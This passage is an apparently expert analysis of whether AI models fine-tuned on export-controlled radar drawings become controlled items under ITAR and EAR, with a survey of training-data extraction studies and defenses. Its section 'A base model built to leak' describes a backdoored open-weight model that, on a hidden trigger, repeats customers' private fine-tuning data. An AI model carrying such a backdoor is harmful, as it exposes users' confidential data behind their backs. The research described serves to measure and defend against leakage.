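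Even if Commerce adopted the wider reading, the contractor would not have a complete answer. The direct-product rule for 600-series technology covers a foreign-made product only if the product is itself a 600-series item, so someone would have to classify the weights on other grounds before the rule could apply. Other direct-product rules, aimed at particular companies or countries, cover wider sets of products, but they also depend on specified technology and destinations. None of these rules makes every product of controlled information a controlled item. They all concern foreign-made goods, so they do not apply to a model the contractor trained in the United States.

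Under the de minimis rule, a foreign item that contains controlled US-origin content becomes subject to the EAR if that content makes up more than a set share of the item's value. The usual threshold is 25 percent, or 10 percent for embargoed destinations such as Iran. For items going to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, any amount of 600-series content makes the item subject to the EAR.

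Suppose a German company pays $200,000 for controlled US technology, fine-tunes a model on it and sells the model for $1 million. If the license fee is a fair measure of the American content, the American share is 20 percent, which is below the general threshold but above the one for Iran. If the company sells the same weights for $500,000, the share rises to 40 percent. The calculation also assumes that the technology is still in the model. Steptoe considers the rule extremely challenging to apply to AI, because it may be unclear which data produced a given output and what the data or the output is worth.

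The category of the weights also affects how the de minimis rule applies. The rule addresses foreign technology mixed with US technology, and foreign software mixed with US software. The American drawings are technology, so if the German company's weights are software, the rule does not clearly cover the combination. If the weights are technology, the company still has to decide whether training "commingled" the drawings with the rest of the model or only used them to adjust it.

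The ITAR also have origin rules. One comes with section 126.7, a license exemption for defense trade among approved parties in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. More than 700 Australian and British persons have joined as Authorized Users, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). These users agree that defense articles they produce from technical data exported under the exemption remain subject to the ITAR's limits on passing them to anyone else.

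This comes closer to the origin argument than anything in the EAR. If a British member makes a radar part from American drawings, it cannot freely sell the part to a third country. If the same company trains a model on the drawings, the term applies only if the model is a "defense article". That phrase includes technical data on the Munitions List, so the term would cover a model that qualifies as technical data but not one that doesn't, even if it came from the same drawings. Because the term is part of an agreement with the US government, a British company would be wise to ask before sharing such a model.

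The other ITAR provision is what export lawyers call the see-through rule. A defense article remains under the ITAR after someone builds it into a product that is not on the Munitions List, so a civilian aircraft with one ITAR-controlled sensor may need State Department approval. Technical data is a defense article for many purposes, and a person could argue that training builds the drawings into the weights.

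The see-through comparison is the best legal support for the argument from origin, but it assumes that the drawing is still in the model. A sensor inside an aircraft remains a sensor, and a mechanic can take it out, whereas training may leave nothing recognizable as the drawing. The comparison is apt if a user can recover the drawing. If nobody can, the contractor has used the drawing without incorporating it, much as a machinist uses a gauge to set up a lathe.

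### The argument from purpose

A model, such as a small radar-signature classifier, can also come under export control because of what its developer built it to do, even if all its training data was public.

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the signal that returns, which depends on an aircraft's size and shape and on any spinning fan or rotor blades. Suppose a company trains a model to classify aircraft by these signals, using examples from a simulator based on published physics and public photographs. The model has about 50,000 weights and uses a few hundred measurements to compute a probability for each of twelve aircraft types. It will run in a fighter aircraft's radar and show the pilot whether a distant object is a bomber or an airliner.

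Under the argument from origin, this model would not be controlled, because no controlled document went into it. Under the argument from purpose, it would be controlled if the fighter radar is on the Munitions List and the weights are software, because the weights perform part of the radar's job and so are directly related to a defense article. The weights could also be controlled under the information test, since a technician setting up the radar's identification function would need these particular numbers. The photographs were public, but that does not exempt the weights, which the company has never published.

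Installing the classifier can change its legal category. As a file on an engineer's laptop, it is probably software and therefore technical data. Once the company programs it into the radar's circuits as firmware, the ITAR treat it as part of the radar or component.

Many entries on both lists use the phrase "specially designed", which both sets of regulations define similarly. The ITAR definition covers software that, as a result of development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the features that put an item on the list. It also covers software for use in or with a defense article, subject to several exclusions.

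Commerce illustrates the "peculiarly responsible" part with a garage door opener. The Commerce list includes some equipment for setting off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so someone could use one to trigger a charge, but it is not specially designed for that purpose because its range and encoding are ordinary. A transmitter with longer range, protection against interference and signals made for blasting caps would be specially designed. By analogy, a general image model that happens to recognize some aircraft resembles the garage door opener, and the fighter classifier resembles the purpose-built transmitter.

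The exclusions depend heavily on what the developer knew. Under the ITAR, software is not specially designed if its developer made it for general purposes, without knowing of a use in a particular product or type of product, or made it for use with both defense articles and goods that are not on the Munitions List. Software is also excluded if it matches the function, performance, form and fit of software already used in an unlisted product that is in production.

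A developer that claims the exclusion because it lacked military intent must prove this with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Knowledge also includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from evidence that a person deliberately avoided the facts, so omitting the word "fighter" from the project plan does not make a classifier general-purpose.

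Suppose a different company builds a similar network for airport radars, to separate birds from drones. Its contracts and design notes all concern airports, and airports already use the model. The company has a good case that the weights are not specially designed for a weapon. An arms manufacturer then buys a copy and fine-tunes it on fighter signatures. The ITAR's definition of development includes modifying an existing design, so the manufacturer cannot rely on the airport company's documents for the new version. The manufacturer's own project records will show a military purpose.

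Retraining need not always have that effect. The ITAR distinguish improvements to the reliability or maintenance of a product already in production from new versions that change its basic performance. This distinction applies to commodities, a term that excludes software, but it is a sensible analogy. Retraining the airport model to reduce false alarms would be routine improvement, while retraining it to identify bombers would be new development.

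The radar contractor's repair assistant has the same two layers. The developer of the open-weight base model probably had no radar part in mind and could call its product general-purpose, but the contractor trained the adapter for one part and has records showing this. If the contractor keeps the adapter separate, it can apply the purpose test to that file alone. Merging the adapter into the base weights produces one large file with a military purpose, even though anyone can download most of it elsewhere.

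SIPRI's method for classifying AI uses this kind of evidence, looking for signs of purpose at each stage of development. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would seldom meet the "required" test, even if the finished model did. Training data gives clearer evidence of purpose as people select, label and augment it for a goal. Unsorted radar recordings could serve many projects, but labeling them by missile type suggests a particular one. Arms manufacturers often commission their own datasets, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

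Purpose is a weaker guide for products made for general use. An off-the-shelf model may perform well in a targeting system even though nobody designed it for one. SIPRI accepts that list-based controls cannot cover all such models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Governments can cover some of these cases with end-use controls, which apply to unlisted items that an exporter sends to a weapons program or certain military users.

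The purpose argument also leaves open how close a relationship has to be. The fighter classifier is an easy case because it works inside the weapon. The apprentice quiz is much harder, and DDTC has not published a definition of "directly related" that would separate the two. The repair assistant lies between them. It does not run inside the radar, but it supports the repair of a particular part, and the ITAR includes "support software" for repair among its examples of software. The safer assumption is that the assistant is directly related, whether the contractor trained it on its drawings or on public textbooks.

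### How lawyers and agencies read the position

Lawyers who write about this question give most weight to purpose and content. Friling Law expects DDTC to consider whether an AI function is uniquely military, whether the company optimized it for the battlefield and how deeply it is built into a weapon system. The firm says weights may be controlled "if they reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities". "Reflect" could cover both recoverable data and military function. The firm also says a training dataset may be technical data if it contains the performance specifications of listed systems or simulation results from controlled mission scenarios.

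On the Commerce side, Steptoe found no entry that broadly covers general-purpose AI software, but dozens that might cover software for a specific application. Its examples are an AI system for optimizing the design of certain advanced chips (3D001), one that supports a listed camera (6D991) and one that operates an unmanned submersible (8D001). In each case, the classification depends on the product the software serves. Lawyers commonly classify a complete AI system as software, as Steptoe does here, even if the EAR's wording fits a bare weights file poorly.

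Commerce's June 2026 directive to Anthropic did little to clarify the categories. Mayer Brown considers it the first time the department has treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. If Commerce regards the models as technology, they should be information for developing, producing or using some other item, but the department did not identify one. It cited its powers to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and to require licenses for items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, that Commerce was responding to these models' cyberattack capabilities and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

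Neither reading depends on training data, so the directive is poor support for the view that fine-tuning on controlled drawings makes a model controlled. It does show that Commerce may restrict a model without first deciding whether it is software or technology. An Anthropic customer has sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeds the department's legal authority.

Neither DDTC nor BIS appears to have published guidance on models trained on controlled data. Steptoe reported in July 2024 that there was no clear BIS guidance even on when a model's output is subject to the EAR. As of August 2026, the ITAR's definition of technical data did not mention models or weights. BIS's November 2026 interim rule repealed the 2025 controls on weights and otherwise deals with advanced chips and remote access to them. SIPRI has asked governments to explain when training data and models count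 as "required" technology or "specially designed" software, and has suggested adding control list entries for particular sensitive uses such as facial recognition.

Just Security attributes part of the difficulty to the age of the framework, which the government designed for discrete transfers, such as one person giving another a drawing. An official can read a drawing and decide what it is, but can tell much less from reading model weights.

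The contractor can still file a commodity jurisdiction request to get an answer about its own model. The ITAR define the relevant criteria for software, according to CustomsMobile. Form is the software's design, logic flow and algorithms. Fit is its ability to connect with a defense article. Function is what the software does, either in direct relation to a defense article or on its own, and performance capability is how well it does that. For the fighter classifier, the contractor would describe the network, its connection to the radar, the aircraft types it identifies and its error rate.

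The source of the training data is not among those four criteria, though it could come up when DDTC considers the history of the model's design and development. If DDTC decides that the classifier belongs under the EAR, the classifier also falls outside the ITAR's definition of "specially designed". The company would then have to determine where the classifier falls on the Commerce Control List.

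## How much training data can be recovered from a fine-tuned model

Whether the radar model's weights reveal technical data depends on what someone can extract from them, and extraction experiments have produced very different results. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, trained a large language model (LLM) on invented names paired with ten-digit numbers and recovered 73 percent of the numbers in full. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, recovered almost nothing from models they had fine-tuned with adapters. Much of the difference comes from how heavily the researchers trained each model and what they asked it.

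### Wording, facts and membership

A model has memorized a passage verbatim if it can reproduce the passage word for word. Extraction means getting training content out of a model by prompting it or examining its weights. A model may have memorized a passage that nobody has yet extracted.

Membership inference tests whether a given document was in the training set. It works because a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it trained on than to similar text from elsewhere. The tester must already have the document, so the test reveals nothing new about its contents. It could help an investigator show that the radar contractor trained on a particular drawing, but it would not give the Dutch engineer any of the drawing's dimensions.

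A model's output can also reveal a fact in different words. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on medical case reports, one of which linked kidney trouble around birth to the mother's use of a drug called nimesulide. Savine scored outputs by the longest run of words they shared with the original. An exact copy scored 100 percent, a version that ended in "intake" instead of "use" scored 85 percent, and one with the phrase "use of nimesulide" scored only 54 percent, although a doctor would learn the same thing from all three.

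Export rules control information regardless of its wording, so the leakage that matters most under them is the recovery of facts. If an engineer learns from the model that a hole must be 12.70 ± 0.02 mm wide, the phrasing makes no difference. A test that counts copied words will find the most obvious leaks but can miss facts that appear in different words.

A fine-tuned model may answer a question correctly because it trained on a particular document, because the base model's public training text contained the answer, or because it guessed. Researchers isolate the document's contribution by measuring counterfactual memorization, which is how much better models perform on a passage, on average, when they have trained on it than when they have not. If models trained with a radar drawing give the right tolerance 90 percent of the time and models trained without it do so 30 percent of the time,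 the drawing accounts for 60 percentage points. A proper measurement requires training many models with and without the document, but a contractor could get a rough estimate by asking the unmodified base model the same questions and comparing the results.

### How researchers measure leakage

The simplest measures compare a model's output with its training text. Some count shared wording, and others estimate similarity of meaning. Wang and Li, for example, used software that converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a close match.

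For membership inference, Savine divided the probability that the base model gives a text by the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. A low ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data. Savine's model was fine-tuned for three passes over about 3,000 short case reports. Given one report from the training set and one from outside it, the test would pick the training report 68 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the adapter, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

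The canary method, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures memorization directly. Researchers plant a made-up string in the training data, train the model, and compare the probability it gives that string with the probability it gives every other string of the same form. They call the result exposure:

exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank(*r*)

Here |*R*| is the number of candidate strings, and rank(*r*) is the planted string's position when the tester sorts the candidates from most to least probable.

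Suppose the radar contractor adds a canary, the line "fixture code 4827," to one of its assembly notes. The code could be any four digits, so there are 10,000 candidates. Exposure is log₂ of the number of candidates minus log₂ of the rank the trained model gives the true code, so each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. If 4827 ranks first, exposure is about 13.3 bits, the highest possible score. If it ranks 100th, exposure is about 6.6 bits, and if it ranks 5,000th, 1 bit. If the model has learned nothing about the code, the rank is random and exposure averages about 1.4 bits.

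Canaries suit a company with export-controlled files, because the test reveals only an invented code and the base model's training data cannot have contained it. Their weakness is that a random code is unlike a real dimension, which appears alongside related text and often follows an engineering convention.

### Early work on memorization

Most early research was on pre-training data. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a language model by letting it generate from an almost empty prompt. Nasr and colleagues later pushed commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT out of their usual answering style, which raised the leakage rate by orders of magnitude.

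In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that fine-tuning only a model's final layer caused more memorization than fine-tuning the whole model. Wang and Li found almost no leakage when they fine-tuned only the last few layers. However, Mireshghallah and colleagues used membership inference and exposure, while Wang and Li looked for training text in the model's output. A model can score high on exposure and still seldom produce the planted string unprompted.

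### An experiment on real engineering designs

The experiment closest to the radar contractor's situation comes from chip design. In *VeriLeaky*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They trained it on a public dataset and 703 of their own circuit modules, developed over years of research that included several manufactured chips. About a third of the modules were cryptographic accelerators.

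The team then asked the model for each module and compared the results with the originals in two ways. One program compared the structure of the code, and a commercial verification tool measured how similarly the two circuits behaved, regardless of how the code was written. Across 27 combinations of settings, the generated circuits were on average 32 percent equivalent to the originals in behavior, ranging from 18 to 47 percent. By the structural measure, up to 38 percent of the outputs counted as leaks.

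These figures probably overstate the leakage. The researchers tested a worst case by reusing the instructions from training, which included each module's name and connections. Also, not every match came from the confidential modules. In a separate test of coding quality, with a summary of each module as the prompt, the best model had about a 40 percent chance of producing a circuit at least 80 percent equivalent to the original in ten tries. A model the team trained with the same settings on public data alone had about a 29 percent chance. The confidential modules therefore account for about 11 percentage points, and the rest reflects standard circuit design and public code.

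*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), a review of the field, states that the *VeriLeaky* models can regenerate industrial-grade accelerators flawlessly. That may be true of individual modules, but it overstates a 32 percent average. The review also reports that leakage rose considerably when the prompt included small structural hints, such as a circuit's interface. A radar engineer who knows what the part connects to could give similar hints without intending to extract training data.

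### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Wang and Li compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA adapters. They trained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion weights on scientific papers from 2023, which were not in GPT-2's original training data. Each model then wrote 1,000 passages from an almost empty prompt, and plagiarism-detection software compared the passages with the papers. With full fine-tuning, larger models leaked more, while the rate for LoRA stayed near zero at every size. When they used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on patient-doctor exchanges, fewer than five outputs passed the 0.8 similarity threshold.

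Their result is consistent with evidence in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) that full fine-tuning fits new data more closely than LoRA, which keeps a model closer to its base. But Segal and colleagues found that an adapter could memorize almost everything. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on the invented names and numbers, and when they prompted it with a name, they recovered on average 9.79 of the ten digits.

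Wang and Li let the model write freely, so a fact came out only by chance. Segal and colleagues supplied the name and asked for the number that went with it, much as an engineer might type in a part number and ask for a tolerance. The format of the training data also mattered. When Segal and colleagues joined short records into long sequences, the adapters memorized too little for the team to test a defense, so the team trained on each record separately.

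An adapter's small size offers less protection than it seems to. A ten-digit number carries about 33 bits of information, so 3,000 of them carry roughly 100,000 bits, not counting the names. Dimensions and tolerances are just as compact. The smallest adapters in Savine's experiments had 262,144 parameters, which take up about 4.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Savine found that membership inference worked better as the adapter's rank increased, but leveled off at a rank of about 50.

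Wang and Li acknowledge that stronger attacks might recover more from LoRA models. Their work supports only the conclusion that an adapter is less likely than full fine-tuning to reproduce training passages when nobody asks for them. It gives the radar contractor little reason to expect direct questions about the part to fail.

### Repetition and training passes

Models leak training text more readily when it appears many times in the training data. Wang and Li varied the number of copies of each paper while keeping the total amount of training text the same. When they fully fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, it began to produce passages nearly identical to the training text at five copies. At twenty copies, the detection software flagged more than half of the outputs as paraphrases of the training text.

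A single appearance in the training data can be enough for a tester to detect a phrase, if the tester knows what to look for. Segal and colleagues planted canaries of three random words in a set of mathematics abstracts and trained on the set for five passes. Canaries inserted once had an average exposure of 24 bits, compared with 28 for three insertions, 29 for ten, and 1.4 for canaries that were never inserted. An exposure of 24 bits means the canary ranks in the top one in 17 million candidates by probability.

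An example in Savine's thesis shows how repetition in the training data interacts with randomness in the model's choice of words. Savine trained a rank-1 adapter on data that included 16 copies of a case report about a reaction in patients who took metoclopramide with the antidepressant sertraline or venlafaxine. The model was then prompted with the first half of a sentence from the report. With little randomness, it completed the sentence exactly. With more randomness, it scored only 20 percent on copied wording but still named metoclopramide and sertraline's drug class.

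Extra passes over the data increase leakage, much as extra copies do. At one setting in the *VeriLeaky* experiment, structural leakage was 27 percent after one pass, 33 percent after two and 38 percent after three. The most accurate model also leaked the most by this measure, so a contractor that tunes for accuracy may also increase leakage. Segal and colleagues made 50 passes in the experiment that produced the 73 percent figure, to encourage memorization. Lighter training would probably cause less leakage.

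### A base model built to leak

The radar contractor started from a downloaded model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest developer could prepare such a model so that the data a customer later trains it on can be extracted.

In the experiments, the developer trains the model before release to repeat questions from its training data when it receives a hidden instruction. The customer then fine-tunes the model on private question-answer pairs. The model keeps this behavior after fine-tuning, so the hidden instruction now makes it repeat the customer's questions. The developer can extract them by querying the finished model, without obtaining its weights.

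The researchers tested four models of 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples. In realistic conditions they recovered up to 76.3 percent of the questions word for word. When they knew how the questions began, they recovered up to 94.9 percent. With one 7-billion-weight model, they used the hidden instruction to recover 39.6 percent of the questions from the tampered version and 9.1 percent from an ordinary one. Larger models leaked more, and the attack also worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA.

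The attack recovers the questions in the training data but not the answers. It could still expose controlled information if the contractor puts that information in the questions. For example, if each question contains the text of a drawing and the answer is a repair procedure, the attack could recover the text of the drawing. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a common default setting that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Their explanation suggests that training the model to predict only the answers would weaken the attack.

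Other precautions did poorly. The tampered models performed as well as ordinary ones on general tests, so a customer would not notice anything wrong. Probing a model with similar requests could reveal the tampering, but not when the trigger was a meaningless phrase. Additional fine-tuning passes sometimes made the leak worse. Running the model on its own machines does help a contractor, because an outside developer cannot query it, but that advantage disappears if the contractor offers the model to customers.

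### When an attack finds nothing

A failed extraction does not prove that the information is absent. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers from the radar model and none reveals a controlled dimension. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or 30 leaks in 10,000 answers. That estimate holds only for the same prompts and settings. A different prompt can give a very different result, as the gap between 9.1 and 39.6 percent in the tampering experiment suggests.

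Most of these studies also used data unlike a contractor's files. The training sets were scientific papers, medical reports, general questions, invented identity numbers and computer code. Only the *VeriLeaky* modules were real proprietary engineering work, and none of the experiments used images of drawings. The invented identity numbers may be the closest match for a parts database, because each record ties a short exact value to a name that a user can type in. That would make the 73 percent figure more relevant than Wang and Li's near-zero rates, though nobody has tested this.

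The researchers could check every answer against the original data, but an engineer who gets a tolerance from the radar model may be unable to tell whether it is real or a plausible invention. Segal and colleagues found that a model's confidence helps with this. Given the start of an abstract from its training set, their model predicted the next token correctly 84 percent of the time, and its most confident predictions were correct more often.

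### Removing copies and hiding values

The easiest defense is deduplication, which means deleting repeated passages before training. According to Segal and colleagues, it reduces memorization in practice but guarantees nothing, and newer attacks increasingly get around it. In their figures, cutting the copies of a canary from ten to one lowered its exposure from 29 bits to 24, still far above the 1.4 bits of a canary the model never saw. Deduplication also removes only repeated text, so it would not remove the radar housing's alloy if 300 different documents each mentioned it.

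A contractor could also hide sensitive values before training. *VeriLeaky* tested a form of this called logic locking, which alters a circuit so that it works properly only with a secret key. Training on locked designs reduced average leakage by just under 10 percentage points in each of the two groups of models tested. It also lowered the code quality score by about 11 points in the group built from the study's best model. The equivalent for a drawing would be to replace each dimension with a placeholder. The model could then explain the drawing's layout but not give the tolerances, which the contractor's staff would want to ask about. Earlier research also found that when names are hidden in ordinary documents, attackers can often reconstruct them from the surrounding text.

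### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one item in a dataset can affect the result of a calculation. A randomized training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one element, and any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. In effect, training must be nearly as likely to produce a given model whether or not a particular document was in the data.

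Developers usually achieve this by modifying ordinary training. For each example, the program calculates how the weights should change and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes for a batch of examples, adds enough random noise to hide any one example's contribution, and updates the weights.

Suppose a model is trained without a certain drawing, and an attacker who queries it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming a tolerance from that drawing. If the contractor adds the drawing and trains with differential privacy at ε = 1, the chance can rise to at most about 2.7 in 1,000 (a factor of *e*), plus δ. This is strong protection for information that appears in only one document.

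The guarantee weakens quickly when the same tolerance appears in several documents. The definition compares datasets that differ in one element, so comparing a dataset that has all *k* documents with one that has none requires applying the inequality *k* times. The factor becomes *e*^(*k*ε), and the δ terms grow too. With five documents and ε = 1, the factor is 148, so the attacker's chance could be nearly 15 percent. With seven, the factor is 1,097 and the limit exceeds 100 percent, so the guarantee no longer rules out anything. A tolerance in 300 documents is far beyond that point.

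The arithmetic gives only an upper limit on leakage, but the training procedure also makes a repeated figure more likely to leak. If three hundred documents contain the same figure, they all push the weights in the same direction and their contributions add up, while the random noise partly cancels out across batches. Differential privacy permits this by design, because this is how a model learns general patterns from many examples, and a fact that recurs throughout the contractor's files counts as a general pattern.

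The contractor could treat all the documents about one part as a single element. The guarantee would then cover the whole group, but the noise would have to hide everything the model could learn from those documents. A repair assistant trained this way would learn little about the part it was built for.

Zhang and colleagues found that even ordinary differential privacy, which reduced the leakage from tampered models, often made the models substantially less useful. Segal and colleagues also say that fine-tuning language models with it lowers their performance or takes more computing time.

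### Unlearning

Unlearning uses further training to remove particular data from a finished model. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included 50 circuit-design problems, then tried to make it forget those problems. They measured how much of the original solutions appeared in the model's answers, which was 65.1 percent before unlearning.

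The most aggressive methods cut the overlap to between 1 and 2 percent. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. It also destroyed the model's general ability, lowering its score on a separate set of coding problems, with fifteen tries per problem, from 82 to 1. A gentler method called SimNPO kept the score at 67 but reduced the overlap only to 60.3 percent. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* credits SimNPO with removing sensitive designs precisely while preserving coding performance, which is more favorable than these figures support. Not all the remaining overlap is memorization, since any correct solution to a circuit problem will resemble the original to some extent.

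To use unlearning, the radar contractor must also decide what the model should forget, because removing a drawing's influence does not remove a tolerance that the model also learned from the assembly notes.

### Combining two models

Segal and colleagues propose a defense that has a mathematical guarantee and did not visibly reduce quality in their tests. They split the training data into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each. For each token, the system runs both models and gives a token a high probability only if both models do. If a private number appears in only one half of the data, the model trained on the other half won't have learned to give it a high probability.

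They illustrate the calculation with two models predicting the next digit of a number. One has memorized the digit and gives 0 a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine digits 0.01. The other has not seen the number and gives every digit 0.10. The obvious way to combine them is to take the lower probability for each digit and rescale the results to add up to 1. That gives 0 a probability of 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53, so an attacker would still guess it. The combination favors 0 because the memorizing model gives the other digits so little probability.

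Segal and colleagues avoid this by first dividing each probability by that model's typical value, the geometric mean of its ten probabilities. The digit 0 then scores 58 in the first model and the others 0.64, while every digit scores 1 in the second. Taking the lower of each digit's two scores and rescaling gives 0 a probability of 0.15, close to the 0.10 of a pure guess. The full method also keeps each model's scores for only its ten most informative tokens and replaces the rest with the base model's scores.

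| Test on Llama 2 7B | One fine-tuned model | Combined system | Data outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average canary exposure, in bits | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ten-digit numbers recovered in full | 73% | under 0.1% | practically 0% |
| Correct guesses of the next token in a mathematics abstract | 84% | 46% | 38% |

The combined system predicted the next token correctly 50 percent of the time on abstracts that neither model had seen, compared with 47 percent for a single model. It must run three models for each token, but they can run in parallel on one graphics processor.

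The guarantee assumes that at least one of the two models never trained on the sensitive fact or an equivalent of it. Repetition makes this hard to ensure, and it is also a problem for differential privacy. If the radar housing's alloy appears throughout the contractor's files, both halves will contain it, both models will assign it a high probability, and the system will output it. Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar examples in the same half, which is workable for near-identical records but harder for a fact scattered among drawings, notes and repair manuals. They also cite earlier experiments in which methods of this kind gave comparable protection when up to a third of the data overlapped.

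The defense works only while the models run together. Each half produces an ordinary fine-tuned model, and the 73 percent figure in the table comes from one of them alone. The defense applies when a person can only send questions to the combined system, but a person who receives the weight files can run either model without it.

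## Whether recoverable data makes the model controlled

A person who holds the radar model's weights can question the model for as long as they like. If the questions eventually produce a tolerance from one of the drawings, it is hard to see why the weights should be easier to export than the drawing. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Controlled information stays controlled in any storage medium.
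2. Model weights that yield controlled information on request store that information.
3. Those weights are therefore controlled.

Unlike the arguments from origin and purpose, the argument from recoverable data depends only on what someone can extract from the model file. Under this argument, a model built to tidy parts lists is controlled if it can also reproduce a controlled drawing, but a model that trained on the same drawings and retained nothing from them is not.

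### The definition of a defense article

The closest legal text is the ITAR's definition of a defense article (22 CFR 120.31). It includes technical data "recorded or stored in any physical form", so a file that stores technical data qualifies even if nobody can read it by eye. The definition also covers "models, mockups or other items", but only if they reveal technical data.

One license exemption supports the reading of "models" as physical replicas. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions of general applicability* lets companies export unclassified "models or mock-ups" that do not work, contain no Munitions List components and reveal no technical data beyond what other exemptions allow. According to the exemption, some of them can reveal technical data if the maker builds them to scale or from the original materials, conditions that apply to physical objects but not to model weights.

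An older version of the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* listed "models, mockups, and other such items", which plainly meant things of the same kind as a mockup. The current phrase, "other items", is slightly looser, but the wording about storage fits the argument better.

### The storage medium

The Department of State leaves little room to argue that the medium matters. In September 2016 it confirmed that anyone who sends technical data abroad from the United States is exporting it, whether they send it on paper, electronically, by word of mouth or in some other way. The year before, it had proposed adding "models" and "electronic media" to its examples of the forms technical data can take. The current definition does not include them, but its list of examples is open-ended, so the omission does little to help a contractor.

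Human memory is the exception. An engineer who remembers the radar drawings can fly to Amsterdam without a license, and exports something only by telling a foreign person what the drawings contain. The ITAR once had an express provision for such travelers, and State explained in 2015 that dropping it would not change the principle. Weights differ from an expert's memory because they are a file that the contractor can copy to a Dutch server. Whoever runs the server can then ask the model anything, whereas the engineer can decline to answer. If weights were treated like memory, the contractor could send them anywhere and would need approval only for the model's answers.

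### Whether the weights store the drawings

The claim that a model's weights store whatever the model can output is the weakest step in the argument. A calculator gives the square root of 12.7 without storing it. A language model that has learned the public tables of standard fits might likewise work out that a hole needs a tolerance of ±0.02 mm without having seen the drawing. Its answer would match the contractor's figure, but its weights would hold only the published tables and a method.

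A model that answers unreliably may still store the controlled data. Suppose the radar model gives the true tolerance 40 percent of the time and no wrong value more than 10 percent of the time. A single answer is a poor guide, but an engineer who asks the same question fifty times should see the true value about twenty times and each wrong one at most about five times, and can therefore pick it out. Similarly, a scratched disc still stores its contents if a machine can read them on repeated attempts. If the true value appeared no more often than several wrong ones, repetition would not help, and it would make little sense to call the value stored.

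A better definition is that weights store a controlled fact if someone who does not know the fact could learn it from them with reasonable confidence. Comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with the base model's is a rough check on whether the fact came from the drawings.

That check has a problem, since general-purpose models may already yield controlled information. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who tries to get missile guidance code or radar schematics from a publicly available American model. If the user succeeds, the model's weights would be a defense article under this argument, even though its developer may never have handled a controlled file. Public information would be exempt, but a model might combine public facts into something that nobody has published.

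A regulator could accept that result and require licenses for general-purpose models, or it could limit the argument to information that a model absorbed from controlled files. That limit is sensible and would restore the information's origin as a second condition. It would not help the radar contractor, which trained its model on the drawings.

### What "reveal" requires

Anyone who argues that weights are one of the "other items" has to show that they reveal technical data. On a narrow reading, an item reveals only what a person sees on inspecting it. Anyone who opens the radar adapter sees 131,072 numbers and learns nothing about radar. On a broad reading, an item reveals whatever someone could extract from it with enough effort. Every metal part would then reveal its own drawing, because a laboratory could measure the part.

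Both agencies' definitions of "release" use the verb "reveal." Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2022), a foreign person's "visual or other inspection" of a defense article releases technical data if the inspection reveals that data. The EAR's version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, is nearly identical. Commerce gave listening and touching as examples of "other inspection."

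In 2016, several commenters asked the Department of State to require a "close examination" that must "actually reveal" technical data. State refused, saying that inspection and examination are synonyms and that some articles may reveal technical data without a close look. It also confirmed that attributes such as size or weight are not technical data in themselves.

State's answer emphasizes what the foreign person learns much more than how hard the person had to look. The warning about mockups supports this reading, since a scale replica reveals its dimensions only to someone who measures it, and its alloy only to someone who tests a sample. Asking questions is the ordinary way to find out what a language model contains, and it takes less skill than testing an alloy. If a model states the tolerance in reply to a plain question, its weights should therefore count as revealing it. The harder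 cases are models that produce the figure only after thousands of attempts or a specialized attack.

### Object code, hardware and encrypted files

Export rules already deal with several things that hold information a determined person could recover, and they do not treat them alike.

The comparison most favorable to the contractor is between the model and object code. A skilled programmer can often reconstruct readable instructions from a compiled program, yet the deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* excludes object code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, argues that if the possibility of laborious extraction does not turn a transfer of object code into a release, the possibility of extracting a model's abilities should not turn access to the model into one.

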